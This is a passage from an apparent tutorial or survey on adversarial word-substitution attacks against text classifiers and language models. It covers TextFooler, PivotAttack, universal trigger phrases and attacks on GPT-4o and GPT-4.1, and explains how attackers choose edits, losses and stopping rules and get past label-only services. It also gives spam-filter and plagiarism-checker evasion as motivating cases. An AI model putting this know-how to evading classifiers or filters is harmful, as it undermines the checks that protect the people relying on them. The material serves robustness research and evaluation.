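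Morris and colleagues raised the minimum similarity until human judges agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. This gave thresholds of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole texts, measured with a different sentence encoder from TextFooler's. They also rejected edits that introduced errors according to LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker. The stricter attack's average ratings for meaning were 4.06 on the IMDB film reviews, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on the shorter Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

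They then removed each restriction in turn to see how much it mattered. The table shows the attack's success against BERT:

| Restrictions | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| All three stricter ones | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
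| Without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The word-level threshold accounted for most of the effect. Without it, even a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98 had almost no effect on IMDB, probably because its reviews are long, so changing one word hardly changes their embeddings.

These falls don't measure the share of attacks that were invalid, because strict thresholds discard good edits along with bad ones. Hauser and colleagues found that workers accepted many swaps with similarities below the thresholds of Morris and colleagues. The thresholds are also meant to preserve meaning, which is a stricter requirement than preserving the label. The remaining success rate, between 5% and 14% on these datasets, is better seen as a rough lower limit on the model's vulnerability to word swaps. The limit is rough because the judges' average on Yelp was still slightly below 4, and even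 an average of 4 leaves room for some bad edits.

### Limits on edits, grammar and fluency

Limiting the number of changed words, the apparent counterpart of ε for text, does little to keep the meaning and label intact. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts with up to 40% of their words changed and found no correlation between the number of changes and whether readers gave the original label. Texts with more changes were less clear and more suspicious, so a limit can still make an attack harder to notice. Measures of word overlap have the same weakness. In tests by Xu and colleagues, HotFlip's texts scored highly on BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, but readers found them poor paraphrases.

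Grammar checkers miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of only 0.97 errors per text. The stricter attack that Morris and colleagues built often swaps one form of a word for another, because the similarity thresholds favour such swaps and the grammar checker often misses them.

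Fluency filters use a language model to reject unlikely texts. Xu and colleagues first tried a version of BERT trained to classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable English, but it scored jumbles of words as highly acceptable. The probability another language model assigned to the text matched human ratings more closely.

Even a perfect fluency filter would not solve the main problem, which is that an edit can change the correct label. If the original sentence is "The film was great", the filter would keep "The film was terrible", which is fluent but changes the label, and reject "The film was grate", which is not fluent but reveals an error. Some gradient attacks, including GBDA, add fluency and similarity penalties to the objective instead of using a strict filter. If the attacker maximises cross-entropy, a high enough loss can outweigh any fixed penalty.

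How strict the filters should be depends on what the tester wants to know. A spammer may not care if readers notice odd wording, as long as they understand the offer. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Both need the changed text to still serve its purpose, so the label matters in both cases, but fluency matters only for the student.

### Language models as judges

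A language model can read the whole text, so it can in principle detect a "not" that barely changes a sentence embedding. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to judge whether modified inputs still mean the same as the originals. Two people also judged 150 of these examples. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

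| Pair of judges | Kappa for equivalent meaning |
|---|---|
| Model and first person | 0.680 |
| Model and second person | 0.639 |
| First and second person | 0.634 |

The model agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but people who disagree this often are an uncertain standard. The study also attacked language models to make them produce false statements, so its judge assessed whether two inputs were equivalent, not which class a text belonged to. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a general statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators, which a tester could apply to judgments about labels.

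A judge's good agreement on a random sample doesn't guarantee good results inside an attack. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 5% of the edits that change a label, and the attacker's search produces 100 such edits for one review. About five will pass, and an attacker who maximises the loss will prefer them to valid edits with a lower loss. The same thing happened with LanguageTool, where the errors it missed determined which edits the attack made. Chiang and Lee therefore recommend testing any filter on the unusual texts that attacks produce as well as on ordinary ones.

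A tester could also ask the language model for the label. The judge is then a second classifier for the same task, and the attack finds texts on which the two classifiers disagree. This is useful if the judge is much more accurate than the model under test. The attack will miss any mistakes the two share, because it rejects every text that also fools the judge. Human readers would still need to check samples of both the accepted and the rejected texts.

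### When image limits are too large

Changes to an image can be relied on to preserve its true label only while the limit on their size is small. Tramèr and colleagues looked for permitted changes to MNIST digits that alter the true label. For each test image, their automated method searched for the closest image of another digit, after small shifts and rotations, then moved the original towards it as far as the limit allowed. They also made some changes by hand. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the new image agreed on a different digit.

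| Limit per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Automated changes that altered the label | Changes by hand that altered the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 in their tests on MNIST. If a quarter of the digits can be altered within that limit so that people would label them differently, a perfect classifier must change its answer on the altered versions. The test would count each change as an error, so the classifier's robust accuracy could be at most about 75%.

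At a limit of 0.4, Tramèr and colleagues tested a network whose designers had proved mathematically that, for 87% of test images, no permitted change would alter its correct label. On the new images, the network's label matched the one people gave for only 60% of those changed automatically and 12% of those changed by hand. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the network would keep giving the old label even after the digit had changed. A perfect classifier would change its label in those cases, so it would score far lower than this network on the test's measure of robustness.

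Tramèr and colleagues call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. The attacker alters the input so that its true label changes but the model's answer stays the same, the reverse of an ordinary evasion attack. The researchers found that networks more robust to ordinary attacks disagreed with people more often on these images.

Adversarial training on text carries the same risk. Training on "The film was terrible" with the label "positive" teaches the model to ignore the word that matters most. Morris and colleagues found that adding TextFooler's examples to the training data slightly lowered accuracy on clean reviews, while adding examples from their stricter attack slightly raised it. However, the stricter attack supplied only 825 examples, compared with TextFooler's 7,382, so quality may not be the only cause of the difference.

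Images and text therefore differ in degree. MNIST is an extreme case for images, because its digits are simple and its usual limits are very large. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues show a goldfinch replaced by a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean length of 19. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by the usual 4/255 gives a length of only about 6. A tester who suspects that the limit allows real changes of label can also reduce it. With images, a smaller ε still leaves a vast number of permitted images to search, but with text, a limit of one word still permits "terrible", and the next step down permits no change at all.

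## What text attacks optimise, and when they stop

An attacker who searched the whole permitted set for the highest loss would often end up with a swap like "terrible". Most word-substitution attacks stop sooner, at the first wrong label. They need only the probabilities that the model returns for each text, not gradients.

### Choosing words by their effect on the score

TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, is a typical example. It works as follows:

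1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the true label, $p_y$, falls.
2. Sort the words by this fall, and drop very common words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the first word on the list, collect up to 50 words with similar embeddings. Keep those that are the same part of speech and leave the text as a whole similar enough.
4. Run the model on the text with each of these candidates in place.
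5. If any candidate produces a wrong label, return the one whose text is most similar to the original, and stop.
6. Otherwise, keep the candidate that gives the lowest $p_y$, provided it lowers $p_y$ at all, and move on to the next word.

Ni, Gong and Liu (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation*, describe PWWS in similar terms, as ranking the words by importance and replacing them in order until the attack succeeds. (The "cross-entropy" in their title is a sampling method for estimating the probability of rare events, not the loss.)

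Step 6 never mentions cross-entropy, but it maximises it over the candidates. Suppose a classifier gives the review "a warm, funny film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the attacker may replace "funny":

| Replacement | $p_y$ | Fall in $p_y$ | Cross-entropy loss | Complement loss | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amusing | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| humorous | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
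| comical | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.85 |

The attacker picks "comical" on every measure. The fall in $p_y$, the cross-entropy loss and the complement loss depend only on $p_y$, and each moves in one direction as $p_y$ falls, so they rank the candidates for a text in the same order. With two classes, the hard margin is $\log(p_y/(1-p_y))$, which also gives this order. Switching to a margin loss therefore can't improve an attack of this kind on a sentiment classifier or a spam filter, although it often improves attacks on image classifiers with many classes.

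Vanishing gradients don't matter here, because the attacker compares values of $p_y$ instead of using gradients. Rounding can still be a problem. If a service reports probabilities to two decimal places and returns 1.00 for every candidate, the attacker can't rank them.

### When there are more than two classes

With more classes, the hard margin can disagree with the other measures. Suppose a bank's software sorts customers' messages into ten types of request, and a message about a lost card has two possible swaps:

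| Text | "Lost card" (true) | "Stolen card" | Eight other types together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Swap A | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Swap B | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Neither swap changes the label, so TextFooler keeps swap A, which has the lower $p_y$, even though swap B brings the text closer to an error. If the next edit moved another 0.05 from "lost card" to "stolen card", the label would change after B but not after A. The same class drift weakens random searches on images. TextFooler checks the label of every candidate in step 5, which catches any swap that already fools the model, so drift can only affect earlier swaps.

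TextFooler partly accounts for competing classes when it ranks words. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's probability to the fall in $p_y$. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, with the true label first. Deleting one word changes these to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and deleting another changes them to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The first word scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, so TextFooler starts with the second, even though deleting the first raises the cross-entropy loss more. With two classes, the extra term never changes the order, because a deletion that changes the label always lowers $p_y$ more than one that doesn't.

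An attacker who receives the full list of probabilities could rank the candidates in step 6 by the gap between the probabilities of the true label and the most probable wrong label. This would take no extra queries. It would probably make little difference on AG News, which has only four topics, but it could help against a classifier with dozens of request types.

### The number of edits

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. The second-to-last column is approximate because it is the average share of words changed multiplied by the average text length.

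| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 3 | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 9 | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 21 | 827 |
| IMDB reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 13 | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 104 | 4,403 |

Even an attack that stops at the first error can change many words, so a limit on the number of edits has a large effect on the result. When Xu and colleagues allowed TextFooler at most seven swaps in Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens, a convolutional network's accuracy fell only from 94.3% to about 87%. Without that limit, Jin and colleagues reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on Yelp from 93.8% to 1.1%. The networks and the lengths of the reviews differ, but the limit probably explains much of the gap.

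Stopping at the first error doesn't guarantee the smallest number of edits, since a later swap can make an earlier one unnecessary. The attacker can look for unnecessary swaps by putting the original words back one at a time and keeping each restoration that leaves the model's answer wrong. Ni and colleagues describe an earlier method, Reversible Jump Attacks, that includes such a step.

Continuing after the first error adds edits that the attacker doesn't need, and each one is another chance to change the true label.

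*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Greedy Attack that always makes a fixed number of edits, $k$. It masks each word or character in turn to find the $k$ most influential positions, then fills each one with the replacement most likely to change the label. Replacement words come from the 500 most frequent in the dataset. Using the same number of edits for every text makes it easy to plot accuracy against attack strength, as Biggio and Roli recommend. But the attack makes all $k$ edits even when one would have fooled the classifier, and because it doesn't check the label as it goes, a later edit could undo an earlier success.

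Greedy Attack reduced the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' character-based network on AG News to that of random guessing by changing five characters. AG News has four topics, so guessing would give about 25%. A fully successful untargeted attack would lower accuracy further, to 0%.

### Capping the reward

Ni and colleagues argue that an attack on a classifier should aim to change the predicted label, because lowering the model's confidence beyond that point makes the text worse. Their attack scores each candidate text by multiplying $1 - p_y$ by the text's similarity to the original, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. The score stops rewarding lower values of $p_y$ once it reaches $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. At that point the cross-entropy loss is $\log K$, and any higher loss means the model's answer is wrong.

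For a two-class task, the cap is exactly at the decision boundary. Suppose the attacker has three texts to choose from:

| Text | $p_y$ | Similarity | Model's answer | Score without the cap | Score with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.99 | Right | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Wrong | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Wrong | 0.76 | 0.40 |

Without the cap, the attacker chooses text 3, which is much less similar to the original than it needs to be. Adding the cap makes the attacker choose text 1, which doesn't fool the model. TextFooler's rule is to take the most similar text that the model mislabels, which here is text 2. The cap prevents excessive changes, but the attacker still has to check that the model's label is wrong.

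On their own, $1 - p_y$ and cross-entropy rank texts in the same order, but the choice between them would matter when the score is multiplied by similarity, because the size of the differences then matters too. With more classes, the cap comes much later than it needs to. For ten classes, the score keeps rising until $p_y$ falls to 0.1, although the label often changes well before that.

### Whether the error transfers to another model

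A higher loss could help an attacker fool a different model from the one used in the search. Xu and colleagues generated adversarial texts against three small sentiment classifiers and then tested them on BERT. TextFooler's texts fooled BERT least often. The original classifier had given its two labels very similar scores on these texts, so the attack had only just crossed the decision boundary. Xu and colleagues conclude that such a change is specific to one classifier and unlikely to fool another.

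TYC, an attack that moves embeddings and then looks for the nearest words, transferred best, but it also changed the texts much more than TextFooler did. When both attacks left one small classifier about 75% accurate on short Yelp reviews, TYC's texts scored 41 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals, while TextFooler's scored 88. BERT's predictions may therefore have changed because TYC had garbled the reviews or changed their sentiment. A better test would run the same attack twice with the same candidate words, stopping at the first error in one run and continuing past it in the other.

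Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, come closer to this. They attack a model they can't inspect by first training a stand-in for it. They point out that a tiny change to a text near the stand-in's boundary can alter the stand-in's label without changing the real model's. They therefore choose swaps that raise the probability of the label furthest from the text in meaning. In tests on two of OpenAI's language models, this raised the average success rate from 37.1% to 45.5%, while the average similarity across all their tests fell from 0.978 to 0.969.

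This supports the idea that the direction of the edits matters for transfer. It doesn't show that continuing the search longer helps, because the search still ends as soon as the stand-in's label changes or the similarity falls to 0.94.

A tester who only wants to measure the robust accuracy of one fixed model needs just one valid error per text, so raising the loss further is unnecessary. Continuing past the decision boundary makes more sense if the target model is unknown or its answers vary between runs.

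### When the model returns only a label

Some services return only a label, without probabilities. The attacker then can't compute any of these losses, and has no reason to prefer one swap to another if both leave the label unchanged.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that many attacks take to this problem. They begin with a heavily altered text that already fools the model, then make it more like the original while checking that the label stays wrong. The attacker optimises similarity, which needs no information from the model, and uses the label only to accept or reject each step. Because the search begins far from the original, it may take many queries to get closer.

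PivotAttack starts from the original text instead. It looks for a small set of words that hold the prediction in place, in the sense that the label usually survives changes to all the other words. For a set $S$, it estimates

$$p_S = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathbf{1}\left(f(z) = f(x)\right)\right]$$

where $f$ is the model's answer and $z$ is a random alteration of the text $x$ that keeps every word in $S$. Each query gives only a yes or a no, but the average can take many values between 0 and 1. Sampling thus gives the attacker a quantity to optimise where the model provides none.

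The attack adds one word at a time to $S$ until $p_S$ reaches 0.85. In the review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it selects "great" first and "character" second. It then replaces the selected words with near neighbours from an embedding space designed to place synonyms close together.

To save queries, PivotAttack chooses between sets with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which runs more trials on the options that are hardest to separate. The algorithm guarantees that $p_S$ for the chosen set is within ε of the best with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where ε is a tolerance rather than a limit on pixels. Liang and colleagues set ε to 0.9 and δ to 0.85, so $p_S$, which lies between 0 and 1, is only guaranteed to be within 0.9 of the best at least 15% of the time. This guarantee is almost uninformative, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

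With a limit of 100 queries per text, PivotAttack succeeded against a recurrent network on 16.8% of Yelp reviews and 50.6% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Choosing the words at random lowered these rates only to 13.7% and 46%, so most of the successes didn't depend on PivotAttack's careful choice of words.

Against BERT, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews. TextFooler, which uses the model's probabilities, succeeded on about 87% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, with an average of 166 queries. Some of that difference arises because TextFooler changed about 17% of the words, while PivotAttack changed about 6%. The Yelp reviews in Liang and colleagues' test data average 133 words, so TextFooler's first step alone would typically exceed the budget of 100 queries. PivotAttack succeeded on 9.7% of these reviews, the same as the best of the seven other label-only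 attacks.

Attacks that can't see the model's probabilities can still produce invalid examples. In "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack selects "hard" and "resist". Liang and colleagues present this as a strength because changing these words destroys the positive sentiment, but that may also change the correct label. For their human evaluation, they asked ten computer science students which words an attack would select and whether the selection seemed reasonable. This doesn't test whether the modified texts keep their labels.

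### One trigger phrase for many texts

A trigger phrase is a short sequence of words that an attacker can add to any text to make the model misclassify it. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, look for three-word triggers to put at the beginning. They minimise the average cross-entropy on a chosen wrong label $t$:

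$$\min_{r} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p_t(r + x_n)$$

Here $r$ is the trigger, $x_n$ is one of $N$ texts outside class $t$, and the plus sign means concatenation. The search averages the gradient over a batch of texts, then ranks replacement words by the same linear estimate as HotFlip.

A trigger phrase tends to push every text towards the same label, which produces errors in one class and prevents them in the other. Suppose a positive and a negative review each have a soft margin of 2, and a trigger moves both by 5 towards "negative". The positive review ends up at −3, with a loss of 3.05, and the negative one at 7, with a loss of 0.001. The total loss has risen from 0.25 to 3.05, but only the positive review is misclassified. Getting both wrong would take a phrase that reverses how the model classifies whatever text follows. Attackers therefore usually choose a label in advance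 and push texts from outside that class towards it.

A targeted loss also keeps a few extreme errors from dominating the sum.

Li and colleagues chose "negative" as the target for two sets of reviews and "Business" for AG News. These are the success rates of an existing search method in their tests:

| Classifier | Embeddings | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Learned with the classifier | 53% | 55% | 30% |
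| Convolutional | Learned with the classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Self-attention | Learned with the classifier | 43% | 15% | 2% |
| Recurrent | From BERT | 43% | 16% | 0% |
| Convolutional | From BERT | 25% | 24% | 4% |
| Self-attention | From BERT | 16% | 10% | 0% |

An attack counts as a success in the table only if the model predicts the chosen label. If the chosen label were "Business" and a trigger made the model label a sports story "World", that would count as a failure, so the untargeted success rate on AG News could be higher than the rate in the table.

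BERT's embeddings made most of the classifiers more resistant to the attack, but older pre-trained embeddings could make them more vulnerable. With GloVe embeddings, which are based on how often words occur together, the attack's success rate against the self-attention classifier rose to 100% on SST-2 and 97% on Yelp. Triggers transferred best between classifiers that used the same pre-trained embeddings.

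To reduce the risk of changing the true label, Li and colleagues excluded sentiment words from the triggers and tested them only on texts of more than ten words. The triggers for recurrent and convolutional networks still tended to contain words that occur in the target class more often than they would if word and class were independent.

Li and colleagues also searched for triggers using only one text and ten slightly altered copies of its embeddings. On SST-2, this search found 16 of the 21 trigger words from the full search. The SST-2 triggers seem to depend more on the classifier's associations between words and classes than on the particular texts. The good-word attacks on spam filters used the same kind of association. On Yelp, however, only one of eight words matched, which Li and colleagues attribute to the much larger vocabulary.

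### Language models as classifiers

A language model can also classify a text when given an instruction such as "answer positive or negative". Before generating each token of its answer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss on "positive" can therefore rise because the model has become more likely to generate something other than "positive" or "negative".

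Take a positive review and two possible edits, and assume that each label is a single token:

| Text | "positive" | "negative" | All other tokens | Loss over the vocabulary | Loss over the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Edit A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 1.61 | 0.10 |
| Edit B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.83 |

An attacker who maximises the loss over the whole vocabulary chooses edit A, which makes the model likely to begin its answer with a refusal or a remark about the review. But "positive" is still more likely than "negative", by an even larger ratio than before. Edit B changes the answer to "negative". The attacker can find edit B by dividing the probability of "positive" by the total probability of both labels before taking the logarithm. The last column shows the result.

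Computing the loss over the whole vocabulary turns a two-class task into one with as many classes as there are tokens. With 30,000 tokens, the loss that guarantees a different answer rises from 0.69 to 10.3. If labels have more than one token, the first token's probability may not distinguish them, because labels such as "very positive" and "very negative" start with the same word.

Whether an answer outside the list counts as an error depends on the application. A program that expects one of two labels may fail if it receives a refusal, so edit A could be a real attack on the program even though it doesn't cause a misclassification. In the two recent studies of language models, Liang and colleagues asked for a single digit and excluded inputs that the models refused to answer, while Wang and colleagues counted any changed answer as a success, including labels that weren't on the list.

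PivotAttack's results cover two small language models, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. "Prompted" models received only instructions (with a few examples for Yahoo), and "fine-tuned" models had further training on the task. Each cell gives the accuracy on unmodified texts, then the attack's success rate within 100 queries, both in per cent.

| Model | Yelp | Yahoo (ten topics) | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | SST-2 |
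|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.5 / 9.7 | 79.1 / 39.7 | 85.0 / 47.5 | 94.2 / 15.5 | 98.6 / 30.6 |
| Gemma 3, prompted | 81.7 / 39.8 | 19.6 / 88.7 | 71.5 / 62.2 | 79.7 / 34.9 | 61.0 / 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 89.0 / 16.1 | 23.7 / 93.5 | 79.7 / 44.1 | 88.5 / 21.8 | 85.3 / 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 98.3 / 3.9 | 64.0 / 46.2 | 97.0 / 32.1 | 97.1 / 6.5 | 95.8 / 29.6 |

The highest success rate, 93.5% on Yahoo, is the least informative because the prompted Qwen2.5 classified only 23.7% of the unmodified questions correctly. It had little accuracy to lose, and such an inaccurate model may change its answer after almost any edit. Fine-tuning made the model much more accurate and lowered the success rate on every dataset. Against the fine-tuned model, PivotAttack beat the next best attack by only 0.2 percentage points on both Yelp and Amazon, or about two texts in the sample of 1,000.

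Wang and colleagues attacked larger commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose sizes OpenAI has not published. The models classified texts from the Emotion dataset into six emotions and texts from SST5 into five grades of sentiment. The attack, TDOA, first collects the target model's answers to 50 texts, groups the texts into three clusters, and trains a stand-in model to predict the cluster. It then sends the target model one modified version of each text, or up to five, and succeeds if any version changes the answer.

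| Attack | Queries per text | GPT-4o, Emotion | GPT-4.1, Emotion | GPT-4o, SST5 | GPT-4.1, SST5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 25–26 | 23.1% | 24.9% | 31.1% | 30.5% |
| CE Attack | 12–17 | 58.0% | 60.3% | 55.6% | 66.8% |
| TDOA, one version | 1 | 40.8% | 50.3% | 32.0% | 50.8% |
| TDOA, five versions | 5 | 63.7% | 75.2% | 56.1% | 80.7% |

("CE" stands for confidence elicitation here, not cross-entropy.)

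These rates probably overstate the number of real errors. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, an attack succeeds if the new answer differs from the model's earlier one, so a change from "joy" to "happy" counts, as does a change from a wrong answer to the right one. Neighbouring grades such as "positive" and "very positive" are also hard to tell apart, even for people. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so the answer could change by chance on any of the five attempts. Sending the unmodified text five times would show how often the answer changes without an attack.

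Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o paraphrase each modified text before classification. Paraphrasing reduced the one-query version's success rate from 40.8% to 21.4% against GPT-4o on Emotion, but only from 50.8% to 44.3% against GPT-4.1 on SST5. Some of the changed answers therefore depended on the attack's exact wording. If an answer stays changed after paraphrasing, the attack may be more robust or the edit may have altered the text's meaning, and a reader has to check the label to tell which.
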